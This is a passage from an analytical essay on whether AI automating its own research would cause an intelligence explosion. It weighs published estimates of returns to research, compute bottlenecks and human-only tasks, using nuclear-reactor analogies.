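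Once the generation time reaches its floor, if each round multiplies A by the same factor, A grows exponentially at a capped rate, with no limit on its level. Suppose each successor is four times as good as its predecessor and takes at least three months to build, about the length of the longest training runs today. At that floor, A doubles every six weeks and grows 256-fold a year. Cutting the floor to one month would let A double about every two weeks and grow nearly 17 million-fold a year. If each round instead adds a fixed amount, A eventually grows linearly. If each round multiplies A by a larger factor than the last, the growth rate keeps rising despite the floor, though A never becomes infinite.

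A minimum generation time therefore resembles delayed neutrons, which slow a reactor's rise in power without lowering k. It gives people more time to respond, which may be very valuable, but it does not stop the growth.

Ord combines the floor and the ceiling into a sequence of phases. In phase 0, human researchers drive progress at an ordinary exponential pace. In phase 1, AI takes over more of the work and the generation time falls towards machine speed, so the growth rate climbs. In phase 2, the generation time can fall no further and A grows exponentially at a much higher rate. In phase 3, A nears its ceiling and its growth slows, giving the curve an S shape. The sequence assumes a constant proportional gain per round, which Ord calls plausible without claiming to have evidence for it. If he is right, the growth rate would level off before capability does, possibly long before. He also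 warns that speed alone could be dangerous. AI that made research ten times faster, without changing the shape of the curve, would fit a decade of progress into each year.

### Why early measurements do not settle the outcome

Ord's results imply that nobody can tell from a stretch of data whether an explosion is under way without knowing the form of the equation. Whether A becomes infinite by some date depends on how the loop behaves at every level of A, and stronger returns later can make up for weak returns now. Ord considers a measured advantage above zero to be limited evidence for an explosion.

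The same difficulty arises even when nobody expects growth to become infinite. In the table's three cases, the advantage lasts for five, ten or twenty doublings. After six months, the speed of progress would be 1.44, 1.50 and 1.53 times its starting value. By the time each loop had slowed to its starting speed, A would have grown by a factor of a thousand, a million or a trillion. Telling the cases apart at six months would require measuring the speed of AI progress to within 2 or 3 percent, and current estimates are far less precise.

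Reactor engineers had better data than this and still got extrapolations wrong, as the BORAX group did with its last test.

A claim that AI progress is levelling off also needs to specify the measure, because different measures can give different answers. Ord points out that the average time a system runs before making a mistake could go to infinity while the percentage of tasks the same system gets right merely reached 100. He considers METR's time horizon, a widely used measure of the length of task an AI can complete, somewhat like the first measure, so an infinite horizon would show perfect reliability on a certain range of tasks but little about abilities those tasks leave out. Cunningham and colleagues allow for a related split, in which improvements in algorithmic efficiency accelerate but improvements in the capabilities that matter to the wider economy do not.

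Ord recommends tracking how the advantage changes over time and asking how far and how fast the generation time can fall. He suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times. In the table, too, the rate at which the advantage shrinks distinguishes the cases more clearly than the speed does. But that rate is harder to measure, because it requires measuring the change in an uncertain quantity.

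### "There is a limit" leaves open where it is

Almost nobody in this debate believes that AI progress can accelerate forever, but a limit need not be a low one. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* imagines two characters borrowed from Galileo watching people stack uranium bricks they don't understand. Simplicio says that all self-reinforcing processes eventually run into limits, so stacking the bricks must be safe. Salviati answers that a supernova does not get infinitely hot either, and that a bullet has a maximum speed and still goes through skin.

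Salviati is right, because SPERT's last burst limited itself and still destroyed the core. In the AI model, a burst's total energy corresponds to 2φ/s, the growth in ln A before the speed falls back to its starting value. The important question is whether society can cope with that much growth in the time it takes.

However, the argument shows only that a limit does not guarantee safety. It gives no reason to think the limit is high. In *But won't we run out of data*, another part of their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that AI techniques could still hit a wall and give humanity a respite.

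Estimates of the ceiling are very high. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) is a rough note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. It estimates that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 computations and assumes that training GPT-6 would take 10^29, so matching the brain's efficiency would gain five factors of ten. Better data and better algorithms than the brain's would add four to ten more. The midpoint of the total is about twelve factors of ten, or some 40 doublings, from software alone. Better chips might add six more. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a similar comparison, in which language models learn roughly 100,000 times less efficiently than people, and puts the upper bound far beyond the human brain.

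The step from the brain to the ceiling is the weakest part of the estimate. It rests on interviews in which people guessed how large such gains might be. In an online discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, the paper that made the estimate, one of its authors called the figures for the limits especially speculative and agreed that the true uncertainty was much wider than the paper had modelled. The wider range includes lower ceilings as well as higher ones.

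Ord adds that something other than physical limits may stop an explosion. Silicon chips could reach their best possible design and still fall far short of what physics allows. Neural networks could turn out to use computing power inefficiently. The available training data may lack information that some skills require, and the AI that starts the process may have flaws that it passes on or cannot overcome. An explosion could stop at any of these limits, so two explosions with different starting points might end at different levels. Forethought likewise says that progress could slow long before it reaches physical limits.

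The height of the ceiling doesn't determine how fast AI would approach it. Suppose the ceiling is Forethought's 40 doublings away and A initially doubles every 4.5 months. With a constant advantage of 0.39, A would reach the ceiling in under 17 months. If the pace stayed constant, it would take 15 years. With an advantage of −0.15, as in the example where r is 0.8, it would take about 227 years. Most people would call only the first of these cases a takeoff.

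### Four questions for each limiting effect

The models don't set values for s or the minimum generation time. Choosing those values for a particular effect, such as a chip shortage or the difficulty of dividing up work, means asking the same questions that engineers ask about a reactor's feedbacks.

The effect of this feedback depends on whether it grows with A or with the speed of progress. Feedback that grows with A, as when researchers use up the easy discoveries, works like fuel burnup. A does not fall when progress slows, so the lost advantage does not return unless somebody finds a new approach, which would be like refuelling. Feedback that grows with the speed of progress, such as a queue for computing time, works more like warm coolant. It eases as progress slows, so it tends to hold the loop at a steady speed.

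Whether a limit acts fast enough depends on its delay compared with the doubling time of A. If a limit takes three months to have any effect and A doubles every 4.5 months, A rises by another 59 percent in the meantime. If A doubles every month, it rises eightfold. In the SL-1 reactor, steam acted too slowly because its delay was long compared with the doubling time of the power.

A limit can end an acceleration only if it can remove the whole initial advantage. If that advantage is 0.39 and the limit can remove at most 0.2, the loop would keep accelerating, though more gently, unless something else intervened. Xenon's effect also has a maximum, and a reactor with enough reactivity in reserve can overpower it.

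Developers might get around this feedback by buying more chips, and the loop would multiply the effect of the purchase. They could also change methods. Chan and colleagues mention that companies could avoid long training runs by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training, though they do not know how far this could go. This would reduce the minimum generation time and so raise the limit on speed, but it would not change any ceiling on capability.

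## Diminishing returns to AI research

Researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each further gain takes more work than the last. These diminishing returns are the most common reason for expecting AI self-improvement to slow down. They would slow it only if r, the returns to research effort, is below 1.

People who expect diminishing returns to prevent a takeoff may mean that r is already below 1, so the acceleration would never start. Or they may mean that r will fall below 1 as software nears the best that a given stock of chips allows, so an acceleration would start and then end. The evidence for these two claims is quite different.

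### How improvements get harder to find

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use a toy model to show how a growing AI workforce can offset the increasing difficulty of research. One AI writes one research paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same chips can then run two AIs. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If the second and third doublings take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the three take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and in the model infinitely many doublings fit into the first eight months. Improvements get harder to find in both cases, but progress slows only if the number of papers needed more than doubles each time the workforce doubles.

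The number of papers needed might rise by a roughly constant factor because a research field contains many separate problems, and some are thousands of times harder than others. Suppose a field has ten problems that each take 1 researcher-year, ten that each take 10 and ten that each take 100. Researchers who start with the easiest spend 10 researcher-years on the first group, 100 on the second and 1,000 on the third. If each solution makes software 26 percent better, each group makes it about ten times better for ten times as much research as the group before, and r is about 1. If each solution makes software only 12 percent better, each group makes it about three times better, and r is about 0.5.

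In this picture, the difficulty of the next improvement depends on which problems researchers have already solved, regardless of how long that took. Diminishing returns therefore resemble fuel burnup more than Doppler broadening, but they reduce the loop's advantage only if r falls as software quality, A, rises.

### Chips and the rest of the economy

The best-known evidence on diminishing returns comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which compares research effort with results across industries, products and firms. It found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), a news report on an earlier version of the paper, puts the fall in chip researchers' productivity at about 6.8 percent a year. Bloom and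 colleagues found similar declines in farming and medicine. For the US economy as a whole, they estimated that research effort has to double about every 13 years to keep growth steady.

The chip figure implies a very high r, although people often cite it as a reason to doubt a takeoff. Between 1971 and 2014, research effort grew 18-fold, or a little over four doublings, while chip density doubled about 21 times. Each doubling of effort therefore came with about five doublings of density, which makes r about 5. Each doubling of density made researchers only about 13 percent less productive. Eth and Davidson cite similar figures for the cost of computing, about 7 over the long run and about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, and they warn that these may be somewhat too high.

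For the whole economy, r is very different. If productivity grows by around 1.5 percent a year while research effort grows by a little over 5 percent, r is about 0.3. Ideas have become harder to find in both cases, yet r differs by a factor of more than fifteen. Knowing that research gets harder is therefore almost no help in determining whether r is above or below 1 in a particular field.

Chip progress did not run away, despite its high r, because people did most of the research. A better chip improves the tools that chip designers use, but the number of designers grew only because companies hired more.

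### How researchers estimate r for AI

Today people still do much of AI research, and this makes it possible to estimate r before the loop closes. If software improves at a steady rate, then

r = growth rate of software quality ÷ growth rate of research effort

The numerator of this fraction usually comes from algorithmic efficiency, the reduction in computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance. The denominator is harder to measure, and most estimates use the number of researchers or papers.

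Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI progress, made several estimates of this kind, and Eth and Davidson list them.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation problem) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, by amount of data needed | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles | 3.5 |

The image recognition estimate ranges from 0.8 to 2.4 and is probably the most relevant to modern AI. Eth and Davidson also estimate r for algorithms of every kind. The median family of algorithms improved by 28 percent a year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 percent a year, which would make r about 4. They advise treating this estimate with particular caution.

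Anson Ho of Epoch AI and the economist Parker Whitfill extended the work to language models in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025). They compared growth in the number of published papers in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language processing with estimates of software progress. Their central values of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with the highest for language models. Chan and colleagues report 90 percent intervals of 1.07 to 3.21 for language models and 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71 for the other two fields. The last two intervals extend well below 1, where the loop would slow down.

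Ho and Whitfill also tried a method that does not count papers. They used OpenAI's growth after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, when its spending on computing grew at a continuous rate of about 1.3 a year and its staff at about 0.85. They gave computing about two-thirds of the weight, to match its share of research spending. By this measure, research effort grew at about 1.15 a year, while software efficiency grew at about 1.1, or threefold a year. Dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by that of research effort gives an r of about 0.96.

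Whether r is above 1 can depend on which published measure of software progress is used. The growth rate of 1.1 means that software efficiency doubles about every seven and a half months. Chan and colleagues use a doubling time of 4.5 months, from more recent data. With the same figures for staff and computing, this would raise r from below 1 to 1.6.

### Why the estimates may be too high or too low

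The strongest reason to think the estimates are too high is that the supply of computing grew rapidly over the same years, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may be due to more chips. Ho and Whitfill think that holding that supply fixed would cut all their estimates by a factor of three, to below 1.

A less familiar problem is that data from a period of steady growth determine the ratio of λ to β but barely constrain either number alone. Here λ is the exponent for how much research speeds up when more effort goes in at one time. Chan and colleagues take averages of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β from Ho and Whitfill's three fields. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, while most economists would expect less than twice as fast. Ho and Whitfill consider values of λ above 1 unrealistic but hope the ratio is still usable.

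Even if the ratio r is right, the speed of a takeoff depends heavily on λ. With λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, the advantage (λ − β) is 0.39, and progress becomes ten times faster in about 17 months. Lowering λ to 0.6 while keeping r the same reduces the advantage to about 0.17, and progress then takes about 20 doublings of A, or about three years, to become ten times faster. Both loops accelerate without limit in the equation, but governments and companies would have about twice as long to react to the slower one.

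Other errors push the estimates down. Most measures of software progress cover pretraining and leave out what developers do afterwards, such as further training on particular skills or connecting the model to tools. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which a single such innovation often improved performance as much as a fivefold increase in training compute, at least within particular domains. Because these gains multiply those from pretraining, Eth and Davidson think counting them might raise r by up to a factor of two. They allow up to another factor of two for new abilities, which efficiency measures miss. Similarly, Chan and colleagues argue that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius.

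Ideas that cross between fields may also bias the estimates downwards. Language models depend heavily on residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network. These came from computer vision, so a count of language papers leaves out their inventors. A fuller count would show slower growth in research effort, and so a higher r, if effort in neighbouring fields and universities grew more slowly than effort inside the AI companies. If it grew faster, r would be lower.

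Some uncertainties could bias the estimates in either direction. Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of software progress, so they assumed that the pace was constant, although they suspect that models trained to reason at length may have sped it up. Another uncertainty is that the published estimates measure how efficiently systems are trained. An automated workforce grows most directly when systems become more efficient to run, and nobody knows whether the returns to research are similar for training and running.

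Eth and Davidson estimate r at about 1 to 4 after adding the missing gains, and at about 0.5 to 2 after allowing for a fixed supply of chips. These adjustments are rough guesses, and each is about as large as the gap between the original estimates and 1. It is therefore quite possible that diminishing returns would prevent any acceleration, but the present data cannot establish this, and they slightly favor acceleration before the adjustment for chips.

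An r below 1 would also permit a lot of progress. In Eth and Davidson's example, r is 0.7 and software doubles in one month when AI first takes over the research. The next doublings are slower, taking 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. A would still rise about 30-fold in a little under a year, perhaps similar to the recent yearly improvement from software, chips and spending combined. Throughout that year, AI systems would already be able to do all the work of AI researchers.

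### How r might fall

The second claim, that r will fall, is hardly controversial, because software must eventually reach the best possible design for a given set of chips, at which point r is zero. People disagree about how far away that limit is and whether r will drop long before software reaches it.

Eth and Davidson see no reason to expect the limit to be just above the first systems that can automate AI research. They argue that humans are probably not the most intelligent creatures possible, only the first on Earth intelligent enough for science. They also note that the brain learns far more efficiently than AI. Forethought bases its rough estimate of 40 doublings of A on this comparison.

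A simple calculation shows how much of a takeoff this allows. Suppose r falls by the same amount with each doubling of A and reaches zero after 40 doublings. Let λ be 1 and A initially double every 4.5 months. The starting values of r below cover the range of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates.

| r at the start | Doublings before r falls to 1 | Growth in A by then | Peak speed, compared with the start | Month of the peak |
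|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 7 | 100-fold | 1.5 times | 23 |
| 1.4 | 11 | 2,800-fold | 3.5 times | 25 |
| 1.9 | 19 | 500,000-fold | 43 times | 16 |

Most people would barely notice the acceleration with an r of 1.2, but it would be overwhelming with an r of 1.9. In every row, the speed peaks before A has completed half the doublings to its limit, so even if the limit is very distant, the acceleration won't necessarily last until software reaches it. If the limit were 20 doublings away instead of 40, the largest peak would fall from 43 times the starting speed to under 7.

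Davidson made a much more careful forecast with Tom Houlden in their 2025 paper on how quick and big a software intelligence explosion would be. They estimated about a 60 percent chance that fully automating AI research would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten. Progress on this scale would be large by ordinary standards but far short of an unlimited explosion. The forecasts also depend on r and the distance to the limit, both of which are quite uncertain.

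Some historical evidence bears on whether r falls gradually. Eth and Davidson point to transistors and solar panels, whose costs fell smoothly as total production grew, over several decades and several factors of ten. This suggests that returns in a technology can stay steady for a long time. However, these trends relate cost to production, not to research effort, and much of the improvement may come from practice in the factory.

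Progress on individual algorithms is less smooth. In the survey behind Eth and Davidson's figure for algorithms in general, close to half of the algorithm families showed almost no efficiency gains on large problems over several decades, while about a quarter doubled in efficiency more than once a year on average. Many computing problems already have a method that is known to be the best or close to it, so further research can do little to speed them up. AI software combines many methods at different distances from their limits, so its overall r could fall gradually even if each component stops improving fairly suddenly.

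Eth and Davidson note that r is more likely to be above 1 if AI automates its own research soon than if automation comes after decades of further human research, because software will have more room to improve and more of the easy gains will remain.

### Chollet and Thorstad

François Chollet, who created the Keras neural network library, published the essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* in 2017. Crivello reproduces its main points in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*. Chollet says that self-improving systems already exist, because human intelligence lies mostly in a civilisation that has long been improving its own tools. Such systems run into bottlenecks, diminishing returns and reactions against them. He writes that in practice they "cannot achieve exponential progress" and tend to improve linearly or along an S-curve.

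This argument is strong because it rests on the record of real feedback loops, not on an equation. Anyone who expects AI to behave differently needs to identify what would make it different. Chollet could answer the apparent counterexample of Moore's law by saying that chip density grew exponentially for decades only because companies kept adding researchers. Bloom and colleagues would agree.

The growth equation suggests the difference might be that improved AI software could itself do research. In the equation, a research staff of constant size makes linear progress when β is 1. The average β from Ho and Whitfill's fields is 1.01, so on their figures, AI software would improve in almost exactly the way Chollet describes if the number of researchers stopped growing. On the same figures, progress would accelerate once the improving software did the research, because A would then raise the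 research effort as well as the difficulty. Science has only had a weaker form of this loop, because better science supports more scientists and gives them better instruments but doesn't copy them.

The record that Chollet cites is therefore good evidence about β but weak evidence about what happens when the workforce grows along with A. His points about bottlenecks are harder to answer this way, because the equation leaves bottlenecks out.

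The philosopher David Thorstad makes the most detailed case against a takeoff in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He argues that proponents have not supported the growth needed for self-improving AI to quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. According to Riley Harris's *Summary* of the paper, Thorstad considers prolonged exponential or faster growth an extraordinary claim that needs many excellent reasons. He adds that good ideas get harder to find, and that even a small decline in research productivity becomes substantial as it compounds over many cycles of self-improvement.

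Compounding growth in the workforce weakens the argument from compounding declines in productivity. Chip researchers became about 13 percent less productive with each doubling of density, which compounded to the 18-fold decline over 21 doublings. A workforce that doubled along with density would have grown about two million-fold in the same time. A small decline in productivity at each cycle is therefore compatible with very rapid acceleration. If λ is 1, r would fall below 1 only if productivity fell by more than half at each doubling.

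Thorstad's argument about the burden of proof is much stronger. An explosion that lasts many cycles needs r to stay above 1 throughout. Estimates with intervals that reach down to 0.4 cannot show that r is above 1 now, let alone after ten more doublings. Defenders of the hypothesis have started to answer with data. Roughly half of *Rebooting the Singularity*, a reply to recent philosophical criticism, is empirical.

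A measures the quantity of AI work, while Thorstad writes about intelligence. A hundred-fold rise in A might mean only a hundred times as many AI researchers of the same intelligence. Ho and Whitfill observe that unlimited copies of GPT-2, a 2019 language model that could barely write a coherent page, would have little effect on the world. They add that intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than efficiency, so r would be lower if measured in terms of intelligence. But greater intelligence may also help research far more than greater numbers, which would make r higher, and nobody has good data on this.

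So Thorstad could be right that AI will not quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, even if r is above 1. A burst of progress could still be harmful. In the middle row of the table, progress peaks at only 3.5 times its starting speed, but by then the same chips can do thousands of times as much AI work as they could at the start.

### Delay, strength and new approaches

Unlike steam in the SL-1 reactor, diminishing returns act without delay. Researchers use up an easy improvement as soon as they find it, so a faster feedback loop cannot outrun the effect. In the table, if A had initially doubled every month instead of every 4.5 months, the total growth and relative peak speed would have been the same, but the middle case would have peaked after five or six months. The total energy of a reactor burst likewise does not depend on the generation time. Diminishing returns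 therefore reliably limit how much progress occurs, but not how quickly it occurs.

The effect of diminishing returns has no maximum, unlike that of xenon, because r eventually reaches zero whatever its starting value. Diminishing returns can therefore remove the whole advantage, but they remove little of it in the first few doublings if the limits of software are as far away as Forethought supposes.

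The advantage could return if somebody found a new source of improvements, the counterpart of refuelling. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, did this for image recognition. A growing AI workforce might find such approaches more often than people have. Eth and Davidson consider the possibility that AI researchers would abandon machine learning and design systems directly, which would avoid long experiments. This is speculative, and each new approach would still have its own limit.

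Growth in computing has also acted as refuelling. Each new scale of hardware let researchers try algorithms that nobody could have tested before, and they may have been picking off the easiest improvements at each scale. Eth and Davidson warn that returns could diminish much more steeply than in the past once the stock of chips stops growing.

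## Limited compute and other inputs that cannot be multiplied

Self-improving software can expand the AI workforce without new hardware, but it cannot make more chips. If research also needs chips for experiments, or people for some of the work, a growing AI workforce has to share a fixed supply of them.

Experiments do not use up chips the way fission uses up uranium. An experiment occupies chips for a while and then frees them for the next one, so a thousand chips can do as much computing next month as this month. Chips therefore resemble a reactor's cooling more than its fuel. In a plant that removes a fixed amount of heat, pulling out a control rod raises the power only briefly. Similarly, adding AI researchers to a company with a fixed stock of chips might speed up progress for a while and then mostly lengthen the queue for experiments. A fixed stock of chips would limit the speed of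 progress without putting a ceiling on capability.

AI researchers would also run on chips. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems became expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading company's chips could support the equivalent of millions of top human researchers, whereas such companies now employ thousands. If the experiments had to share the same chips, each researcher would have less than a thousandth of the computing that a human researcher has now. Companies already have to divide their computing between running AI workers and running experiments. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

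### When extra researchers stop helping

The benefit of adding researchers depends on how well they can make up for scarce computing. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of computing, companies use about σ percent more computing per researcher. The two inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1, as they would be if researchers could replace most experiments with careful thought, and complements when it is below 1. When σ is 0, they work only in fixed proportions, like lorries and drivers, where extra drivers deliver nothing without extra lorries.

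The usual formula for research effort is

effort = [w × C^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − w) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here C is the computing available for experiments, L is the number of researchers, and w is the weight on computing. In the table, w is one half, C stays at 1 and L increases.

| Researchers | Effort at σ = 2 | Effort at σ = 1 | Effort at σ = 0.5 | Effort at σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
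| 2 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 100 | 30 | 10 | 1.98 | 1 |

At a σ of 0.5, effort could not rise above 2 even with an unlimited number of researchers, and a tenfold increase in researchers already brings it most of the way to 2.

A limit of this kind can stop a takeoff early even if computing matters little at first. Suppose λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, the averages from the last section, σ is 0.5, and computing has a weight of only a tenth. Effort can then rise at most tenfold. If A, the quality of the software, doubles in 4.5 months at first, its growth rate is about a fifth higher by the time A has risen 3.5-fold. The growth rate falls back to its starting value when A has risen tenfold, after about 13 months. Without the computing limit, the growth rate after a tenfold rise in A would be about 2.5 times its starting value and still increasing. Once effort stops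 rising, software improves by about the same amount each month, as it would with a human staff of constant size.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what explosive growth in software would require if the stock of chips stayed fixed. When σ is above 1, λ must exceed β, as usual, which means r must be above 1. When σ is exactly 1, λ multiplied by the weight on researchers must exceed β. If that weight is a third, r must be above 3, which matches Ho and Whitfill's view that a fixed supply of chips would reduce their estimates by a factor of three. When σ is below 1, β must be negative, so that improvements get easier to find as software gets better. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then cause an explosion by themselves.

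These conditions describe what happens eventually. With a σ of 2, equal weights, and the same λ and β as before, progress would slow until A had risen almost sevenfold, and then accelerate. A slowdown soon after AI takes over the research would therefore be weak evidence of a lasting limit.

### What four companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, which measures how easily a company can swap staff for computing, from 27 observations of OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Each observation covers one company in one year. Headcounts come from a business database, and wages come from financial statements, job advertisements and salary websites. The price of computing is the rental rate for the chips each company was probably using. They assumed that each company chose the cheapest mix of staff and computing, which let them infer σ from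 how companies responded to changing prices.

The simplest version of their model counts computing in raw operations and gives a σ of 2.58, which makes computing and researchers strong substitutes. The other version counts the experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest training runs, and gives a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that researchers and experiments work only in fixed proportions.

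The two versions disagree because the price of raw computing fell while the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose. For example, if the price of computing falls to a third while the largest training runs become ten times bigger, a frontier-sized experiment costs 3.3 times as much. Meanwhile, computing takes a growing share of research spending. If researchers need only raw computing, companies responded to its lower price by buying far more of it in place of labour, so the two are substitutes. If researchers need frontier-sized experiments, companies spent a larger share on them even as they became more expensive relative to labour, which suggests that labour could not replace them.

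The main question is therefore whether useful experiments have to grow along with frontier training runs. Whitfill and Wu point out that if raw compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate, but it changed it completely. However, they have better data for the raw-compute version.

The weakest figure is the amount of computing that went to research. Whitfill and Wu set it at a third of training computing for every company and year, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. By contrast, Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10 percent to final training runs. The error would matter little if the true ratio stayed the same over the years, but nobody knows whether it did.

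Whitfill and Wu warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong because fixing the ratio also fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments. Taken literally, the estimate implies that research effort hardly grew in a decade when software improved rapidly, which could be true only if improvements were not getting harder to find. It seems more likely that the number of experiments grew or that σ is above zero.

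Whitfill and Wu tried several variations and got broadly similar results. Estimates from the frontier version stayed close to or below zero. Those from the raw-computing version ranged from 2.77, when they adjusted for a possible outside factor affecting both wages and computing, down to 0.89, when they changed how they calculated the price of computing. They describe the 0.89 as qualitatively similar, but it is below 1, where computing would eventually stop an explosion. With so few observations, neither version settles the question. In a later note published by METR, Whitfill and Tom Cunningham list shortages of computing, experiments and data among the reasons an acceleration might fizzle out, but say the evidence isn't overwhelming for any of them.

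### Why better algorithms do not make room for more experiments

Whitfill and Wu explain why better software does not relieve the compute shortage if experiments have to match the scale of frontier training runs. Suppose a company's research chips can complete nine experiments a year at the size of its largest training run, and its algorithms then become ten times as efficient. The same chips could now complete 90 experiments of the old size. But the company also uses the new algorithms in its largest training run, which produces a model that would previously have needed ten times as much computing. Experiments at that new scale take up as many chips as before, so the company can still complete only nine a year.

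The company could keep its models at the old size and run 90 experiments, but it would give up the better model that the algorithms made possible. It could also move chips from running AI researchers to running experiments. If it started with half its chips on each, this would at most double the number of experiments, however good the software became.

### Gains that grow with scale

Whether experiments must be as large as frontier models depends on how well results from small models carry over to large ones. The computing needed to train a language model to a given level of performance fell by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, according to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a statistical study of hundreds of models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small models, with at most 29 million adjustable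 parameters, to find out which inventions produced this gain. They removed newer components from a modern design and measured how much more computing the older version needed to reach the same accuracy.

In these small models, all the tested improvements together reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, but some of the improvements overlap. Including published estimates for untested improvements still left the total factor under 100.

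Most of the missing gain seems to come from inventions that help more as training runs grow. The largest is the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues put the gap at a factor of about 77 for 2017 training budgets, and they extrapolate to a factor of 352 for 2023 budgets, counting only an early Transformer. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data contributes another factor of 3.7 at the 2023 scale, but almost nothing in small models. Improvements that help equally at every scale contribute a factor of 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. The two improvements that depend on scale account for 88 percent of that total, measured in doublings.

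If this is right, much of the apparent progress in software comes from buying more chips. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever-larger modern models. The efficiency of these models' algorithms grows by about 63 percent a year when measured against the LSTM, because the LSTM falls further behind as scale increases, but it does not grow at all when measured against a plain Transformer. Estimates of r that use the first kind of measurement would be too high for a takeoff on fixed chips. The scale-independent gain, 2.6-fold over eleven years, is about 9 percent a year, and dividing that rate by Tadepalli's measure of recent growth in research staff gives an r of about 0.1.

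That value is too pessimistic as a forecast. With a fixed supply of chips, the gains from old inventions would stop growing, but a new invention could still bring a large gain at the current scale, as the Transformer did in 2017. The experiments also leave out the choice of training data and most of the work developers do after the main training, and they include no inventions after 2023.

The extrapolation is uncertain because Gundlach and colleagues tested small models and projected the results to far larger training budgets. The historical estimate is also 6.5 times their total. The earlier statistical study found negligible improvement over time in the relationship between scale and performance, but it inferred this from published models, while Gundlach and colleagues compared designs directly. Their result would still hold in a weaker form if the difference in scaling were somewhat smaller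 than they estimate, because the two scale-dependent improvements account for most of the gain even when that difference changes by a quarter in either direction.

### Tasks that only people can do

Human researchers are also in fixed supply over a takeoff of a year or two. If AI systems can do most but not all research tasks, the tasks left to humans could slow the research as a whole. Benjamin Jones (2025) concludes in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how well it performs them, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

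Tadepalli's model calculates how much the remaining human tasks restrict research. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution σ between them that is below 1. If AI can do a share α of them, then even with an unlimited number of AI researchers, research output cannot exceed

human research output × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

where "human research output" is what the same people would produce without AI.

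| Share of tasks AI can do | Highest output at σ = 0 | Highest output at σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2 times | 6 times |
| 90 percent | 10 times | 370 times |
| 99 percent | 100 times | 130,000 times |

When σ is 0, people can only concentrate on the tasks that are left, so if AI takes over half, they finish the other half twice as fast. A σ of 0.61, Tadepalli's central value, also lets research shift towards the tasks AI does well. The limit on the speedup is severe while AI can do half the work, but it becomes very loose as the share approaches 100 percent, and a shortage of experiments or chips would probably limit research first.

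An explosion in this model requires fast enough progress in both what Tadepalli calls capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, the amount of work each chip does on those tasks. Improving efficiency alone adds AI researchers but leaves them waiting for people to do the remaining tasks, while improving capability alone spreads the same number of AI researchers over more tasks. For an explosion, each doubling of cumulative research has to more than double both the number of AI researchers that the chips can run and the ceiling set by human tasks.

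Because no list of AI research tasks exists, Tadepalli estimates the share of them that AI can do from METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time. He assumes AI can do every task shorter than the horizon and none longer. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work. He counts only the 46 percent of growth in the horizon that comes from better software, because the model holds chips fixed.

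On these figures, each doubling of cumulative research raises the human-task ceiling about 11-fold and the number of AI researchers about 2.1-fold. Both must at least double, so the second only just meets its condition. When Tadepalli varied the inputs over the ranges that published evidence supports, both conditions held in 49 percent of the draws, which he stresses is not the probability of an explosion. The human-task condition failed in only about 14 percent of the draws, and efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80 percent. In this model, slow growth in the number of AI researchers is more likely to prevent a takeoff than human-only tasks are.

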